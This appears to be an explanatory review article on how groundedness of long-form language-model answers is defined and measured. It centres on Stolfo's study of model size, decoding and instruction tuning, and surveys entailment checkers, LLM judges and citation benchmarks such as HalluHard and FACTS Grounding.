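# How model size, decoding strategy and instruction tuning affect the groundedness of long-form answers

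## What does it mean for a long answer to be grounded in its sources?

Groundedness is the degree to which an identifiable source supports a language model's text. Researchers study it mainly in systems that answer questions from documents, such as a chatbot that reads web pages, contracts or medical papers before it replies. A long-form answer consists of one or more full sentences. The risk of unsupported text grows when an answer is longer than one sentence. For example, a three-sentence answer can give a correct fact in the first sentence and an invented one in the third.

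*Groundedness in Retrieval-augmented Long-form Generation* (Stolfo, 2024) prints several answers in which Falcon 180B, the largest language model in the study at 180 billion parameters, mixes correct and fabricated content. Asked how many times Brazil has won the FIFA World Cup, the model correctly answered five and listed the right years. It then added that Germany is the only other country with as many wins, although Germany has four.

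### Correct, grounded and factual

"Correct" describes a whole answer. Stolfo counts an answer as correct when it contains at least one of the answer strings listed in the question set, so giving the right number of Brazilian wins is enough. "Grounded" describes a sentence that a source supports, whether or not the sentence is true. "Factual" means true of the world, whatever the sources contain. The claim about Germany is false, and Stolfo marks it as a fabrication, but the answer that contains it still counts as correct.

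In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) proposed that a passage P supports a sentence s if an ordinary reader would agree with the statement "According to P, s". This test allows paraphrase and simple inference. For example, a passage that gives George Harrison's date of birth, in February 1943, and the release date of his first solo album, in November 1968, supports the sentence that Harrison was 25 when the album came out, even though it doesn't state his age. Long answers also contain many sentences like "he was 25 years old", which a reader can't judge without using the surrounding conversation to work out who "he" is and what time the sentence refers to.

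Rashkin and colleagues deliberately left the truth of the source, P, out of the test and treated source quality as a separate check, so a sentence can be grounded and false. In early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team posted two blog entries and two research reports about bixonimania, an eye condition they had made up. By April of that year Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and ChatGPT were all presenting it as real, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. A sentence that repeats those reports is grounded in them, whether a chatbot found them by live search or absorbed them in training. Stolfo points out that better data can reduce such errors, but in 2024 knew of no solution for text that is neither grounded nor accurate.

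A sentence can also be true but ungrounded. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) give the example of a BBC article about the race for London mayor. One model's summary correctly placed the election in 2016, but the article did not contain the year. The journalist who wrote the human summary had added it too. Maynez and colleagues call this a factual hallucination and consider it acceptable if it improves the summary, though they report that the field had no consensus on this. The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) also says that such additions could improve a summary.

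Ungrounded additions can be harmful, because a detail the source does not support may well be false. When Maynez and colleagues had people inspect summaries of 500 articles, more than 90% of the hallucinations that added outside information were wrong. Those summarizers were far weaker than today's models, and the ones with broad pretraining already did better than the rest, so the percentage should not be applied to current models.

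A grounded answer is not necessarily useful. In *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025) give the example of a request to summarize the main reasons why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter. The reply was that the company had faced challenges that affected its revenue, which the financial report fully supports but which gives no reason for the fall. Jacovi and colleagues disqualify such replies before scoring the rest, because a model could otherwise score well by being vague.

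### Retrieve-then-read, and where the content comes from

Stolfo's models answered in an arrangement that researchers call retrieve-then-read, a form of retrieval-augmented generation. It has three steps:

1. Search. A retriever takes the question and returns a few passages from a collection of texts. For ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions with several right answers, Stolfo's retriever returned three paragraphs from Wikipedia.
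2. Prompt. The system puts the question and the passages together into one input. These passages are the source documents. Stolfo also included an instruction and two or three worked examples.
3. Answer. The language model reads the prompt and writes its reply, sentence by sentence.

One of the worked examples is the question of who played Galen in *Planet of the Apes*. The first paragraph covers the television series, in which Roddy McDowall took the part. The second covers the 1968 film and names Wright King. The third lists other members of the film's cast and doesn't help answer the question. The model answer combines the first two paragraphs to match each actor with the right production. A good long-form answer has to combine facts in this way, and each time it does, it can introduce a false connection between them.

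Search can fail to find the relevant documents, and then even a careful reader can't find the answer in them. For two other question sets, whose questions require facts from several documents, Stolfo skipped the search and supplied texts known to contain those facts.

A model given good documents may still answer from parametric knowledge, which is whatever it stored in its weights during training. Stolfo's instruction allowed this by telling the model to answer "possibly using the provided search results". Because nobody can simply read the fact behind a sentence from a model's weights, Stolfo looked for support in the model's training text or a close substitute. Four sentences by Pythia 12B, a 12-billion-parameter model whose training text is public, show the possible outcomes. All four come from answers that were counted as correct.

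| Question | Claim in the model's sentence | Support in source documents | Support in training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| When did the Brisbane Broncos last win a premiership? | In 2006 | Found | Not found |
| When will the Sagrada Familia be complete? | In 2026, after a start in 1882 | Not found | Found |
| What are the rivers in the garden of Eden? | Pishon, Gihon, Tigris and Euphrates | Found | Found |
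| What bodies of water surround Cabo San Lucas? | The Gulf of California links the Pacific to the Atlantic | Not found | Not found |

A source can support a sentence even if the model didn't use that source to write it. For example, a model asked for the capital of Germany and given a document that contains the answer may well write "Berlin" from parametric knowledge and cite the document afterwards. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call this post-rationalization in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, and it accounted for up to 57% of citations in their experiment. The resulting sentence is still grounded. A groundedness score is therefore evidence that a reader could check the sentence against the source, but much weaker evidence that the model relied on the source to write it.

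### Which support counts

Stolfo counts a sentence as grounded if either the source documents or the training data support it, and defines a hallucination as content that neither supports. Jacovi and colleagues count only the document in the prompt. They instruct the model to answer from that document alone, and they fail the whole response if it contains a single unsupported claim. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes a second version of their benchmark that uses newer models as judges but keeps the same prompts and the same restriction.

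The measured share of supported sentences depends on which sources count, even when the answers stay the same. For Pythia 12B on ASQA, Stolfo found that about 44% of sentences had support in the documents, the training data or both. Stolfo also reports that 34% had support in the training data and about a quarter had support in both. If those figures describe the same set of sentences, about 9% had support in the training data alone, and counting only the documents would give roughly 35%. A 44% from one study and a 35% from another therefore wouldn't be enough to show that the first model was better.

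The two rules also favor different answers. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives an example in which the document dates Google's founding to 2001 and the model writes 1998. The model's date is correct and plenty of training text supports it, so the sentence is grounded under the either-place rule. It fails the documents-only rule, and the paper classes it as a hallucination because it contradicts the input. 1998 is the better answer for someone who wants to learn about Google. But when someone asks what a particular contract or patient record contains, a model that overrides the text with its own knowledge is dangerous, however often it is right.

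*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses both the input and the training data as references but treats them separately. An intrinsic hallucination is inconsistent with the input, while an extrinsic one is inconsistent with the training data and can be neither supported nor refuted by the input. Maynez and colleagues had used "intrinsic" for distorting what a document contains and "extrinsic" for adding to it. Bang and colleagues distinguish both kinds of hallucination from factual errors. For example, a model whose training data ended in September 2023 may still name Tokyo as the site of the latest Summer Olympics after the 2024 Games in Paris. They do not count this false answer as a hallucination because it is consistent with both the input and the training data.

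Much of the disagreement over groundedness is about which source an answer should be checked against. *Listen to the Context* (2025), a study of answers to climate questions, uses the same basic procedure to score faithfulness, a common near-synonym of groundedness, by checking answers against the reference text, and factuality by checking them against a whole knowledge base. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) want every evaluation to state the reference "world" against which it judges a model. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) uses separate benchmarks for the separate kinds of hallucination because the definition shapes what a benchmark measures. That reasoning seems right, and it matters especially when comparing models, since a change of definition can be mistaken for a change in the model.

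### Size, decoding and instruction tuning

Stolfo studied how model size, decoding strategy and instruction tuning affect the share of grounded sentences. Model size is the number of parameters, the weights set during training. These weights hold the model's parametric knowledge and whatever skill it has at reading a prompt. The models in the study ranged from 70 million to 180 billion parameters. Greater size could raise or lower groundedness, since a larger model may read its documents better but may also have more parametric knowledge to add.

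A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the prompt and the answer so far. The decoding strategy is the rule that uses these probabilities to choose a token, which is added to the text before the process repeats. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws one at random, with likelier tokens drawn more often. Beam search keeps several partial answers and prefers the one whose tokens are most probable taken together. The same model with the same prompt can therefore write a grounded sentence under one rule and an ungrounded one under another. For example, when the Brazil answer reaches "the only other country that has won as many times as Brazil is", no country fits, but the decoding rule must still pick a token.

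The third factor is training after the first stage. A base model has learned only to predict the next token in a large body of text, which, as Jacovi and colleagues put it, encourages text that is generally plausible. It has not been specifically trained to answer questions or keep to a document, which is one reason to put worked examples in its prompt. Instruction tuning continues the training on examples of requests and good responses, so the model learns to respond to a question by answering it. Developers often follow it with preference tuning, in which the model learns from judgments about which of two responses is better. Whether either kind of tuning improves groundedness depends on how far the examples and judgments favor answers that are well supported, rather than just fluent and complete-looking.

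In Stolfo's results, groundedness varied with model size, decoding strategy and instruction tuning. Larger models wrote more grounded text, but the clear gain came with Falcon 40B and 180B, and the Pythia models showed no marked trend between 1 and 12 billion parameters. Beam search produced more grounded text than greedy decoding or sampling in a comparison using only Pythia 12B on ASQA. Instruction-tuned models, also on ASQA, tended to give more correct answers and a larger share of grounded sentences than their base versions.

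## How is groundedness measured, and how far can the measurement be trusted?

Measuring how grounded long answers are requires a set of questions, a rule for which answers count as correct, and a way to decide whether anything supports each sentence. Stolfo automated all three and had people check samples of the results.

### The procedure, step by step

The questions came from three public sets, ASQA, HotpotQA and StrategyQA. HotpotQA questions require facts about several Wikipedia entities, and a good answer explains how those facts connect. StrategyQA questions also require several facts, but their answers are True or False. Stolfo skipped the search for HotpotQA and StrategyQA, so a failed search could explain an ungrounded sentence only on ASQA, where the three retrieved paragraphs may not contain the answer.

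The models came from the Pythia, Falcon, MPT and Silo families. The choice was limited because the procedure requires access to a model's training text, or something close to it.

For correctness, Stolfo used an exact-match score:

EM = (expected answer strings that appear in the answer) ÷ (all expected answer strings)

If an answer scores above zero, all its sentences go into the correct group, even those that contain none of the expected strings. The score is least informative on StrategyQA, where random guessing would be right about half the time. Stolfo left out the StrategyQA results for Pythia and Silo because those models barely beat chance.

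For groundedness, a checker G reads one document d and one sentence s. It returns 1 if the document supports the sentence and 0 if it doesn't. The sentence then gets a score against a whole collection of documents:

g(s) = 1 if G(d, s) = 1 for at least one document d, and 0 otherwise

Stolfo computed g(s) twice for every sentence, once against the documents in the prompt and once against the training data. Running the checker over an entire training corpus would take far too much computation, so Stolfo first cut the corpus into passages of 768 characters, roughly 130 words each. A small model then turned every passage and every sentence into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the checker read only the five passages whose vectors were closest to the sentence's. Preparing each corpus still took 12 machines about a day, and finding the closest passages for the sentences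 that one model wrote on one question set took 20 machines about 12 hours.

The two results put each sentence into one of four groups: supported by the documents only, by the training data only, by both, or by neither. The groundedness scores are the shares of sentences in each group.

One question in ASQA is which bodies of water surround Cabo San Lucas, at the tip of Mexico's Baja California peninsula. The expected strings are "Pacific Ocean", "Gulf of California" and "Sea of Cortez". Stolfo uses this question to illustrate the exact-match score, under which an answer containing the first two strings gets 2/3. Pythia 12B wrote that the Sea of Cortez is part of the Pacific, and that the Gulf of California connects the Pacific to the Atlantic. That sentence contains all three strings, so it would score 3/3 by the formula, but it is nonsense because the Sea of Cortez and the Gulf of California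 are the same body of water, which doesn't lead to the Atlantic.

One of the retrieved paragraphs describes a rock arch where the Pacific and the Gulf of California meet. A passage from the training data compares the weather on the two sides of the peninsula. Neither mentions a route to the Atlantic, and the checker returned 0 for every document it read. The sentence therefore has no support from either source, although the answer it belongs to is correct.

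### Entailment models

Stolfo's checker is an entailment model, a classifier that judges whether one text supports another. It is trained on labelled pairs of texts to detect differences that counting shared words would miss. *TRUE* (2022), the study behind this checker, gives the example of a text in which Tommy Lee produced some tracks and Michael Beinhorn played drums on them. A paraphrase that swaps the two men uses almost the same words but is wrong about both.

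The model that Stolfo used has 11 billion parameters. Its input is a document marked "premise" followed by a sentence marked "hypothesis", and an output of "1" means that the document supports the sentence. *TRUE* requires all the factual information in a text to be consistent with the source, but exempts opinions and small talk. It compared 12 automatic measures on 11 sets of human-labelled texts and found entailment models among the best. But those texts were summaries, dialogue replies, paraphrases and claims for fact-checking, rather than long answers written from several documents, so performance on long answers had to be tested separately.

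### Checking the checker by hand

Stolfo and four other people each reviewed 20 of the checker's decisions, 100 in total. They agreed with 82% of the decisions overall, and with 98% where the answer was correct and the checker had found no support. The sample contained equal numbers from the four groups, so the 98% comes from at most 25 sentences. If it covers all 25, the reviewers agreed with only about 77% of the other 75 decisions. In those disagreements, the checker had either found support that wasn't there or credited the wrong source. An "ungrounded" label therefore looks more reliable than a "grounded" one.

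The reviewers could see the checker's decision while they judged it, which tends to raise agreement, so Stolfo's 82% is probably somewhat too high. In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025), where GPT-4o was the checker, human judges gave the same label as GPT-4o in 56% of cases when they started from scratch and in 72% when they could see its label. The two conditions used different topics, so seeing the label may not explain the whole difference.

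The reviewers also saw only the passages that the search had found, so they could have missed support elsewhere in the training data. To investigate this, Stolfo checked whether 50 sentences labelled ungrounded were true, and found that 40 were false. For example, Pythia 12B wrote that Australia first appeared at the Summer Olympics in Sydney in 2000, but it first appeared in 1896.

A false sentence is less likely to have support in the training data, so this is decent evidence that the search missed little. It suggests that missed passages account for at most about a fifth of the ungrounded labels. The true share could be higher, because training data also contains false statements and a sample of 50 leaves a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way.

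### Which models the procedure favors

The rule for g(s) requires a single document to support the whole sentence. Suppose a model answers the *Planet of the Apes* question in one sentence that names both the film actor and the television actor. Both facts are in the retrieved paragraphs, but no paragraph contains both, so the sentence fails. It would pass if the model split the facts into two sentences. Stolfo acknowledges the problem and suggests checking sentences against several documents joined together. *MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced a smaller checker, makes the same one-document assumption and reports that none of its test sets required more than one document. HotpotQA and StrategyQA are harder cases because their questions require combining facts.

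The rule can also inflate measured groundedness, because each additional document gives the checker another chance to find support by mistake. If a checker wrongly passed an unsupported sentence on 5% of documents, and its mistakes were independent, eight documents (three retrieved and five from training) would let through about a third of unsupported sentences. Real mistakes are surely not independent, but a study will still find more false support as it checks more documents.

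The search of the training data also differed between model families. Stolfo searched the full corpora of Pythia and Silo, but used C4, a public collection of web text, for MPT and Falcon. C4 makes up about 60% of MPT's training data, so some sentences that MPT learned from the other 40% will look ungrounded. Falcon's developers built its corpus in a similar way to C4, but finding a passage in C4 doesn't prove that Falcon was trained on it. These problems affect comparisons between families, such as Falcon with Pythia, much more than comparisons of sizes within a family.

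Stolfo searched the pretraining corpora but not the instruction-tuning examples. Any fact that a model learned during tuning therefore counts as ungrounded unless it also appears in those corpora. This puts instruction-tuned models at a disadvantage, so it can't explain why they scored higher than their base versions.

Finally, the checker reads each sentence without the question or the rest of the answer, so it cannot identify the person in a sentence such as "he was 25 years old". Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, collected claims from 14 test sets for checkers and asked a language model which ones a reader could verify without the surrounding text. They discarded about 42% as ambiguous or unverifiable.

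### Long documents

Entailment models do worse when the supporting fact is in a long text. In *Characterizing Attribution and Fluency Tradeoffs for Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2023), Aksitov, Chang and colleagues had five people rate whether the evidence supported each answer Google's PaLM gave in 100 dialogues. An entailment model that read the whole evidence, up to 900 tokens, agreed with the majority of raters 75% of the time. Always choosing the more common label would have agreed with them 60% of the time.

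Aksitov and colleagues then ran the same model on every pair of neighboring sentences in the evidence and kept the highest score, which raised agreement to 87%. Two-sentence windows worked best of the sizes they tried. However, a claim is now scored as ungrounded if its support lies in two distant sentences, much as it is under Stolfo's rule if its support is spread over two documents. Stolfo's training passages were short, so they probably avoided most of the problem with long texts.

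The human ratings also depended on how they were collected. To save money, Aksitov and colleagues had raters judge two answers to the same question one after the other, one from greedy decoding and one from sampling. The resulting labels matched those from separate sessions 93% of the time, which puts a practical ceiling on what any checker could achieve. When the answers were judged together, raters were more likely to find support for the greedy answer and less likely to find it for the sampled one. The measured difference between decoding strategies can therefore be larger or smaller depending on how researchers arrange the rating sessions.

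### Splitting answers into claims

A sentence often makes several claims, and a checker that returns one label per sentence can't record that most of them were right. *MiniCheck* gives the example of a summary sentence according to which airlines argue that weather and labor problems are beyond their control, but experts disagree. In the interview behind it, the expert accepts the point about weather. The sentence splits into four claims:

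1. Airlines argue that weather is beyond their control.
2. Airlines argue that labor problems are beyond their control.
3. Experts disagree about the weather.
4. Experts disagree about labor problems.

Only one of the sentence's four claims, the one about experts and the weather, lacks support. The sentence scores 0 when checked as a whole and 3/4 when checked claim by claim. A study that splits sentences into claims can therefore report a much higher groundedness score for the same text than a study that checks whole sentences.

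Splitting an answer into separate claims means running the checker many times. *MiniCheck* counts 26 to 41 claims in biographies of 110 to 150 words, so checking each claim against five documents takes 130 to 205 runs. The paper instead trained a small model to check all the claims in a sentence together. GPT-4 wrote the training examples. For each claim, it produced two sentences that support the claim only in combination, then a document that included both. Omitting one of the two produced a nearly identical document that no longer supported the claim. The resulting model, with 770 million parameters, matched GPT-4 at about 1/400 of the cost and didn't require splitting.

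Splitting does not always make other checkers more accurate. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) cites several studies in which the benefit depended on the length of the input and the strength of the checker. Splitting can also fail to break up a complex statement. An error analysis in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that the checker then tended to accept the whole statement because the evidence supported part of it.

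Splitting sentences into separate claims seems most useful for finding errors in long answers. In the Cabo San Lucas sentence, it would isolate the claim about the Atlantic. When comparing models, using the same unit for all of them matters more than using a small one.

### Language models as judges

A general-purpose language model can also act as the checker when prompted to judge whether a document supports a claim. According to LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, a public ranking of checkers, this can easily cost over ten times as much as writing the answer. Checking the ranking's examples cost up to $100 with GPT-4, compared with as little as $1 with a small model.

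Thakur and colleagues compared GPT-4o's judgements with an unusually large set of human labels. Judges from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology assessed answers from 45 question-answering systems, labelling each pair of sentence and cited passage as full, partial or no support. In the 6,742 pairs they judged from scratch, they chose "no support" 35% of the time, while GPT-4o chose it only 18% of the time. GPT-4o was more lenient, but it wasn't always the one in error. An independent judge who reassessed 537 pairs agreed more with GPT-4o than with the original human judges, though not closely with either. GPT-4o's labels and the original human labels put the 45 systems in a similar order (a rank correlation above 0.79), so model judges are more trustworthy for ranking systems than for deciding whether a given sentence has support.

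The judges in *The FACTS Leaderboard* have a harder task, since they must pass or fail a whole answer. Its developers tested candidates on 320 answers that people had already rated. The published precision and recall imply the following counts:

| Judge | Grounded answers accepted (of 252) | Ungrounded answers caught (of 68) | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, original prompt | 249 | 10 | 81% |
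| Gemini 2.5 Flash, revised prompt | 210 | 33 | 76% |
| GPT-5, revised prompt | 183 | 46 | 72% |

Gemini 1.5 Pro had the highest accuracy of the three models but was nearly useless at finding ungrounded answers. A judge that accepted every answer would have been 79% accurate. The developers therefore chose judges by a measure that gives equal weight to grounded and ungrounded answers, and picked Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. GPT-5 still missed about a third of the ungrounded answers and rejected more than a quarter of the grounded ones. A judge's overall accuracy is hard to interpret without also knowing how many ungrounded answers it caught.

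### Documents written from known facts

Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, avoids checkers by filling a database with invented entities and facts and using templates to turn it into readable documents. The database determines the correct answer to every question, so a program can score replies without human labels or a model judge. If a model may have seen the test in training, the invented facts can be replaced with new ones.

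Some of the questions ask about things that the documents don't contain. For example, if the database has no company called Norvale, any figure a model gives for Norvale's rent is made up. A model's fabrication rate is the share of these questions that it answers with made-up information. Roig used this method to compare 35 models.

The scoring is much cleaner than an entailment model's, but it measures something narrower. A model that correctly declines to answer about Norvale may still add an unsupported sentence to a correct answer about another company. Because the facts are invented, the model also has little useful parametric knowledge to draw on, whereas a large part of Stolfo's study concerned how models mix documents and memory.

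### Tracing answers to the training data

Stolfo's search of the training data was approximate and, for two of the four model families, used a substitute dataset. Newer tools can search a model's full training data. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes one for the OLMo models, whose developers publish all their training data. For the largest OLMo model at the time, the data comprised 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens, including the instruction and preference data.

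OLMoTrace finds the longest stretches of an answer that occur word for word in a training document. It uses an index that sorts the training text alphabetically from every starting point. It keeps the stretches with the least common wording, retrieves up to ten documents for each and ranks the documents by relevance. This takes under five seconds for an answer of about 450 tokens. In one case, it traced a step in a solution to a competition mathematics problem to a document used in post-training, the stage that Stolfo's search left out.

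But a document can share words with an answer without supporting it, and Liu and colleagues warn against treating the retrieved documents as evidence for the answer or as its cause. A document may contain a statement only because its writer is denying it. A false sentence can also be made up of familiar phrases. "The Gulf of California" must occur in thousands of documents, even if none of them states that it leads to the Atlantic.

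A correct paraphrase, on the other hand, may have no exact match. In *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026), renaming the variables in the test code broke exact matches at each new name, and OLMoTrace fell far behind a rival method at finding the source of anything longer than 15 tokens.

The two methods complement each other. Exact matching could find candidate documents throughout the training data, a search by meaning could add paraphrases, and an entailment model could then check whether any of these documents supports the sentence. With a fully open model such as OLMo, this would remove the need for a substitute corpus and cover the missing instruction data.

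### How accurate are checkers now?

Hobbs and Hinson (2026), who sell the checker they evaluate, report the broadest recent test in *GauntletScore*. They used LLM-AggreFact's 29,320 test claims, which come from 11 datasets with human labels. The score is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims that a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it catches. Guessing would score 50. In November 2026 the best published average was 79.5. Hobbs and Hinson's system, which splits claims and combines the verdicts of three models, matched it.

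The average covers a wide range of scores. Three of the 11 sets consist of sentences from long answers to questions. The best published checker scored 89 on one of them, 76 on another and 60 on ExpertQA, whose questions come from specialists in various fields. Scores also still fall as documents get longer. Hobbs and Hinson tested two commercial models individually, and both scored about 80 on documents under 200 words and between 74 and 75 on those of 800 words or more.

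Some of the checkers' apparent errors are actually mistakes in the human labels. Seo and colleagues reviewed 1,749 claims from 14 test sets, including all 11 in LLM-AggreFact, and judged 6.7% to be mislabelled and 9.1% to be ambiguous. In one ambiguous case, a reader had to know that "Red Devils" is a nickname for Manchester United. After they corrected the labels and removed the ambiguous claims, a 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck dropped from second to fifth among nine checkers.

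The labels changed most in AggreFact-CNN, a set of news summaries, where only 21 of 47 claims originally labelled unsupported kept that label. Hobbs and Hinson report their largest advantage on this set, which is a reason to be cautious about that advantage.

Human annotators also miss errors. For *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025), annotators first marked 1,627 errors. A language model then proposed more for people to review, and the total rose to 2,131. A checker that had found the extra 504 errors would have lost points for them under the original labels.

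Imperfect checkers distort groundedness scores in a predictable way. If p is the true share of supported sentences, a the share of supported sentences that the checker accepts, and b the share of unsupported sentences that it catches, then

measured share = a × p + (1 − b) × (1 − p)

One commercial model that Hobbs and Hinson tested accepted 89% of supported claims and rejected 67% of unsupported ones. At those rates, it would give a score of 61% to a model whose sentences were 50% supported, and 72% to one whose sentences were 70% supported. Both scores are too high, and the true gap of 20 points shrinks to 11. If the error rates are the same for both models, the scores still rank them correctly, but the real difference is larger than the reported one.

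The error rates often differ. That commercial model accepted 97% of the supported claims in AggreFact-CNN but only 77% in AggreFact-XSum, whose summaries paraphrase heavily. Suppose 70% of each of two models' sentences are supported, but one model stays close to its documents' wording and the other rephrases. With these acceptance rates, and b unchanged, the first would score 78% and the second 64%. A decoding strategy that leads a model to copy more could therefore raise its groundedness score even if no more of its sentences are supported.

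## How often do correct answers contain ungrounded sentences?

In Stolfo's baseline, Pythia 12B on ASQA, about 44% of the model's sentences had support in some source. About 48% of the sentences were in correct answers, meaning answers with at least one expected string, and nearly half of those sentences had no support.

This surprised Stolfo, who had expected most sentences in a correct answer to trace back to the documents or the training data, because a correct name or date suggests that the model had access to relevant information. Stolfo had no such expectation for incorrect answers, because a model can also get a question wrong by writing well-supported sentences about the wrong thing.

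Correct answers were still better grounded than incorrect ones. If "nearly half" means 47%, then 53% of the sentences in correct answers had support, compared with about 36% in incorrect answers. The presence of an expected string is therefore fairly weak evidence that the text around it has a source.

These are percentages of sentences. The percentage of correct answers with at least one ungrounded sentence must be at least as high, and is probably much higher. Suppose every correct answer had three sentences and 47% of those sentences were ungrounded. The share of answers containing at least one would be 47% if the ungrounded sentences were concentrated in as few answers as possible, and 85% if they occurred independently. Ungrounded sentences probably cluster somewhat because some questions are harder than others, so the real share would fall between the two.

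### Other models, and how to read the charts

Stolfo compared MPT 7B, Falcon 7B, Silo 1.3B and Pythia 12B on three question sets. A substantial fraction of the sentences in each model's correct answers were ungrounded on every set reported. Even for Falcon 180B, about a quarter were ungrounded.

Stolfo presents these results as bar charts that are easy to misread. The height of a bar is the share of all the model's sentences that belong to correct answers, so a taller bar means a more correct model. The colours divide each bar according to where support for the sentences was found, so the proportions within the bar show groundedness. Sentences from incorrect answers don't appear in the bars.

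For example, suppose one model's bar reaches 30%, with 15 points ungrounded, and another's reaches 60%, with 20 points ungrounded. The second model's ungrounded segment is larger, but it makes up only a third of the bar, compared with half for the first model. The second model wrote more ungrounded sentences inside correct answers mainly because it had more correct answers.

### Answers with citations

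Stolfo's models date from 2023 and would do badly on most tests today. Newer models can search the web and cite what they find. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) tested how often those citations support the models' claims. They define hallucination much as Stolfo does, but outsiders can't search a commercial model's training data, so they required models to cite a source for every factual claim and checked the sources instead.

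The benchmark has 950 starting questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. After each answer, a second language model plays the user and asks a follow-up question, until the conversation contains three answers. In the first three subjects, the unit is a claim. A judge built on GPT-5-mini examines five randomly chosen claims from each answer, up to 1,500 per subject for each model. It searches the web, opens the cited pages and PDFs, and decides two things about each claim:

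1. Reference: does the cited source exist, with the details the model gave?
2. Content: does the source support the claim?

A claim counts as a hallucination if it fails either check. In one example, a model cited the paper behind SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, to support the claim that the test covers time-sensitive knowledge. The paper exists and the citation details are accurate, but the claim is wrong because SimpleQA questions had to have answers that do not change over time.

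With web search, Claude Opus 4.5 had an average hallucination rate of 30.2%, and GPT-5.2 in thinking mode had 38.2%. Without search, the rates were 60.0% for Opus and 53.8% for GPT-5.2. These averages combine the share of hallucinated claims in three subjects with the share of failed responses in programming, where a single nonexistent function or package fails the whole response. Across the three subjects scored by claim, the averages with search were about 31% for Opus and 46% for GPT-5.2.

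Search helped most on questions about research papers and medical guidelines, such as those from NICE, which advises Britain's health service. On the medical questions, search cut Opus's rate from 85.6% to 29.2% and GPT-5.2's from 74.0% to 48.8%. But GPT-5.2's rate on legal questions was 33.5% without search and 35.6% with it, and Opus did slightly worse on programming questions with search.

For research questions, Fan and colleagues report the two kinds of failure separately. Each figure is a percentage of the claims checked:

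| Model | Reference fails | Content fails | Hallucinated claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 thinking | 28.1 | 73.8 | 75.3 |
| GPT-5.2 thinking, with search | 6.4 | 51.6 | 52.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6 | 83.9 | 84.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with search | 7.0 | 29.5 | 29.6 |

Search removed most of the bad references but far fewer of the unsupported claims. If all the columns describe the same claims, about three quarters of Opus's remaining hallucinations and nearly nine tenths of GPT-5.2's cited a genuine source that did not support them. A reader who checks only that the paper exists will miss these errors. They are the closest equivalent in cited answers to Stolfo's correct answers with invented sentences, because the correct part makes the rest look reliable.

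GPT-5.2's higher rate may partly reflect its tendency to cite papers that it had not read in full. It cited research papers more often than Opus did, and many of these exist mainly as PDFs that the models could not open from the search results. Opus cited more encyclopedic pages, which it could read.

To test the judge, Fan and colleagues had two postgraduate students label more than 120 claims from ten responses to research questions. The judge matched the labels the students agreed on for 97% of references but only 88% of content decisions. The students matched each other on 92.5% of content decisions. Opus's 30% could therefore be off by several points. The 23-point gap between the two models on research questions looks too large to be mostly judging error, unless the judge makes many more mistakes on PDFs than on web pages.

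The rates also come from questions chosen to be difficult. Half of the research questions came from papers with only 5 to 30 citations. In the subjects that require citations, rates also rose over the course of a conversation, and between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a first answer reappeared in later ones. However, the judge only checks claims with a citation, so an invented sentence without one doesn't affect the rate.

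### Answers from a supplied document

FACTS Grounding, a benchmark by Jacovi and colleagues, gives the model a document of up to 32,000 tokens, which removes the need to find and open sources. The model also receives a request that it can fulfil from that document alone, such as a summary or an answer to a question about a medical study. Two judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, grade each response as a whole, and one unsupported claim is enough to fail it. The score is the average of their pass rates.

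*The FACTS Leaderboard* gives these percentages for the second version, published in December 2025. The last column comes from a separate test, FACTS Parametric, in which models answer short factual questions from memory.

| Model | Responses that pass on grounding | Correct answers from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 | 63.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9 | 30.7 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 | 55.8 |
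| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 | 76.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1 | 30.6 |
| Grok 4 | 54.7 | 58.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0 | 43.2 |
| o3 | 36.2 | 57.1 |

Even the best model failed on about a quarter of the requests. All of these models now have successors, but a newer model isn't necessarily better grounded. GPT-5.1 scored almost 20 points below GPT-5, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 5 points below Gemini 2.5 Pro. But on HalluHard, GPT-5.2's thinking mode did 11 points better than GPT-5's when neither could search.

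Changing the judges can affect a groundedness score as much as changing the model. *FACTS Grounding*, a page on the aggregator LLM Stats, lists 87.8% for a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro and 85.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, apparently from the first version of the benchmark. Under the second version's judges, the two models scored 74.2% and 69.9%. The preview may have differed a little from the released model, but stricter judging is the most likely reason for the drops of about 14 and 15 points.

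A true rate is also hard to work out from these scores. In the developers' test against human ratings, the two judges accepted an average of 78% of grounded answers and 42% of ungrounded ones. At those rates, a model whose every answer contained an unsupported claim would still score 42%. Yet o3 scored 36%, and OpenAI's smaller o4 mini scored 29%. Either the judges caught a far larger share of errors from these two models than they did in the test, or they disqualified many answers as unhelpful.

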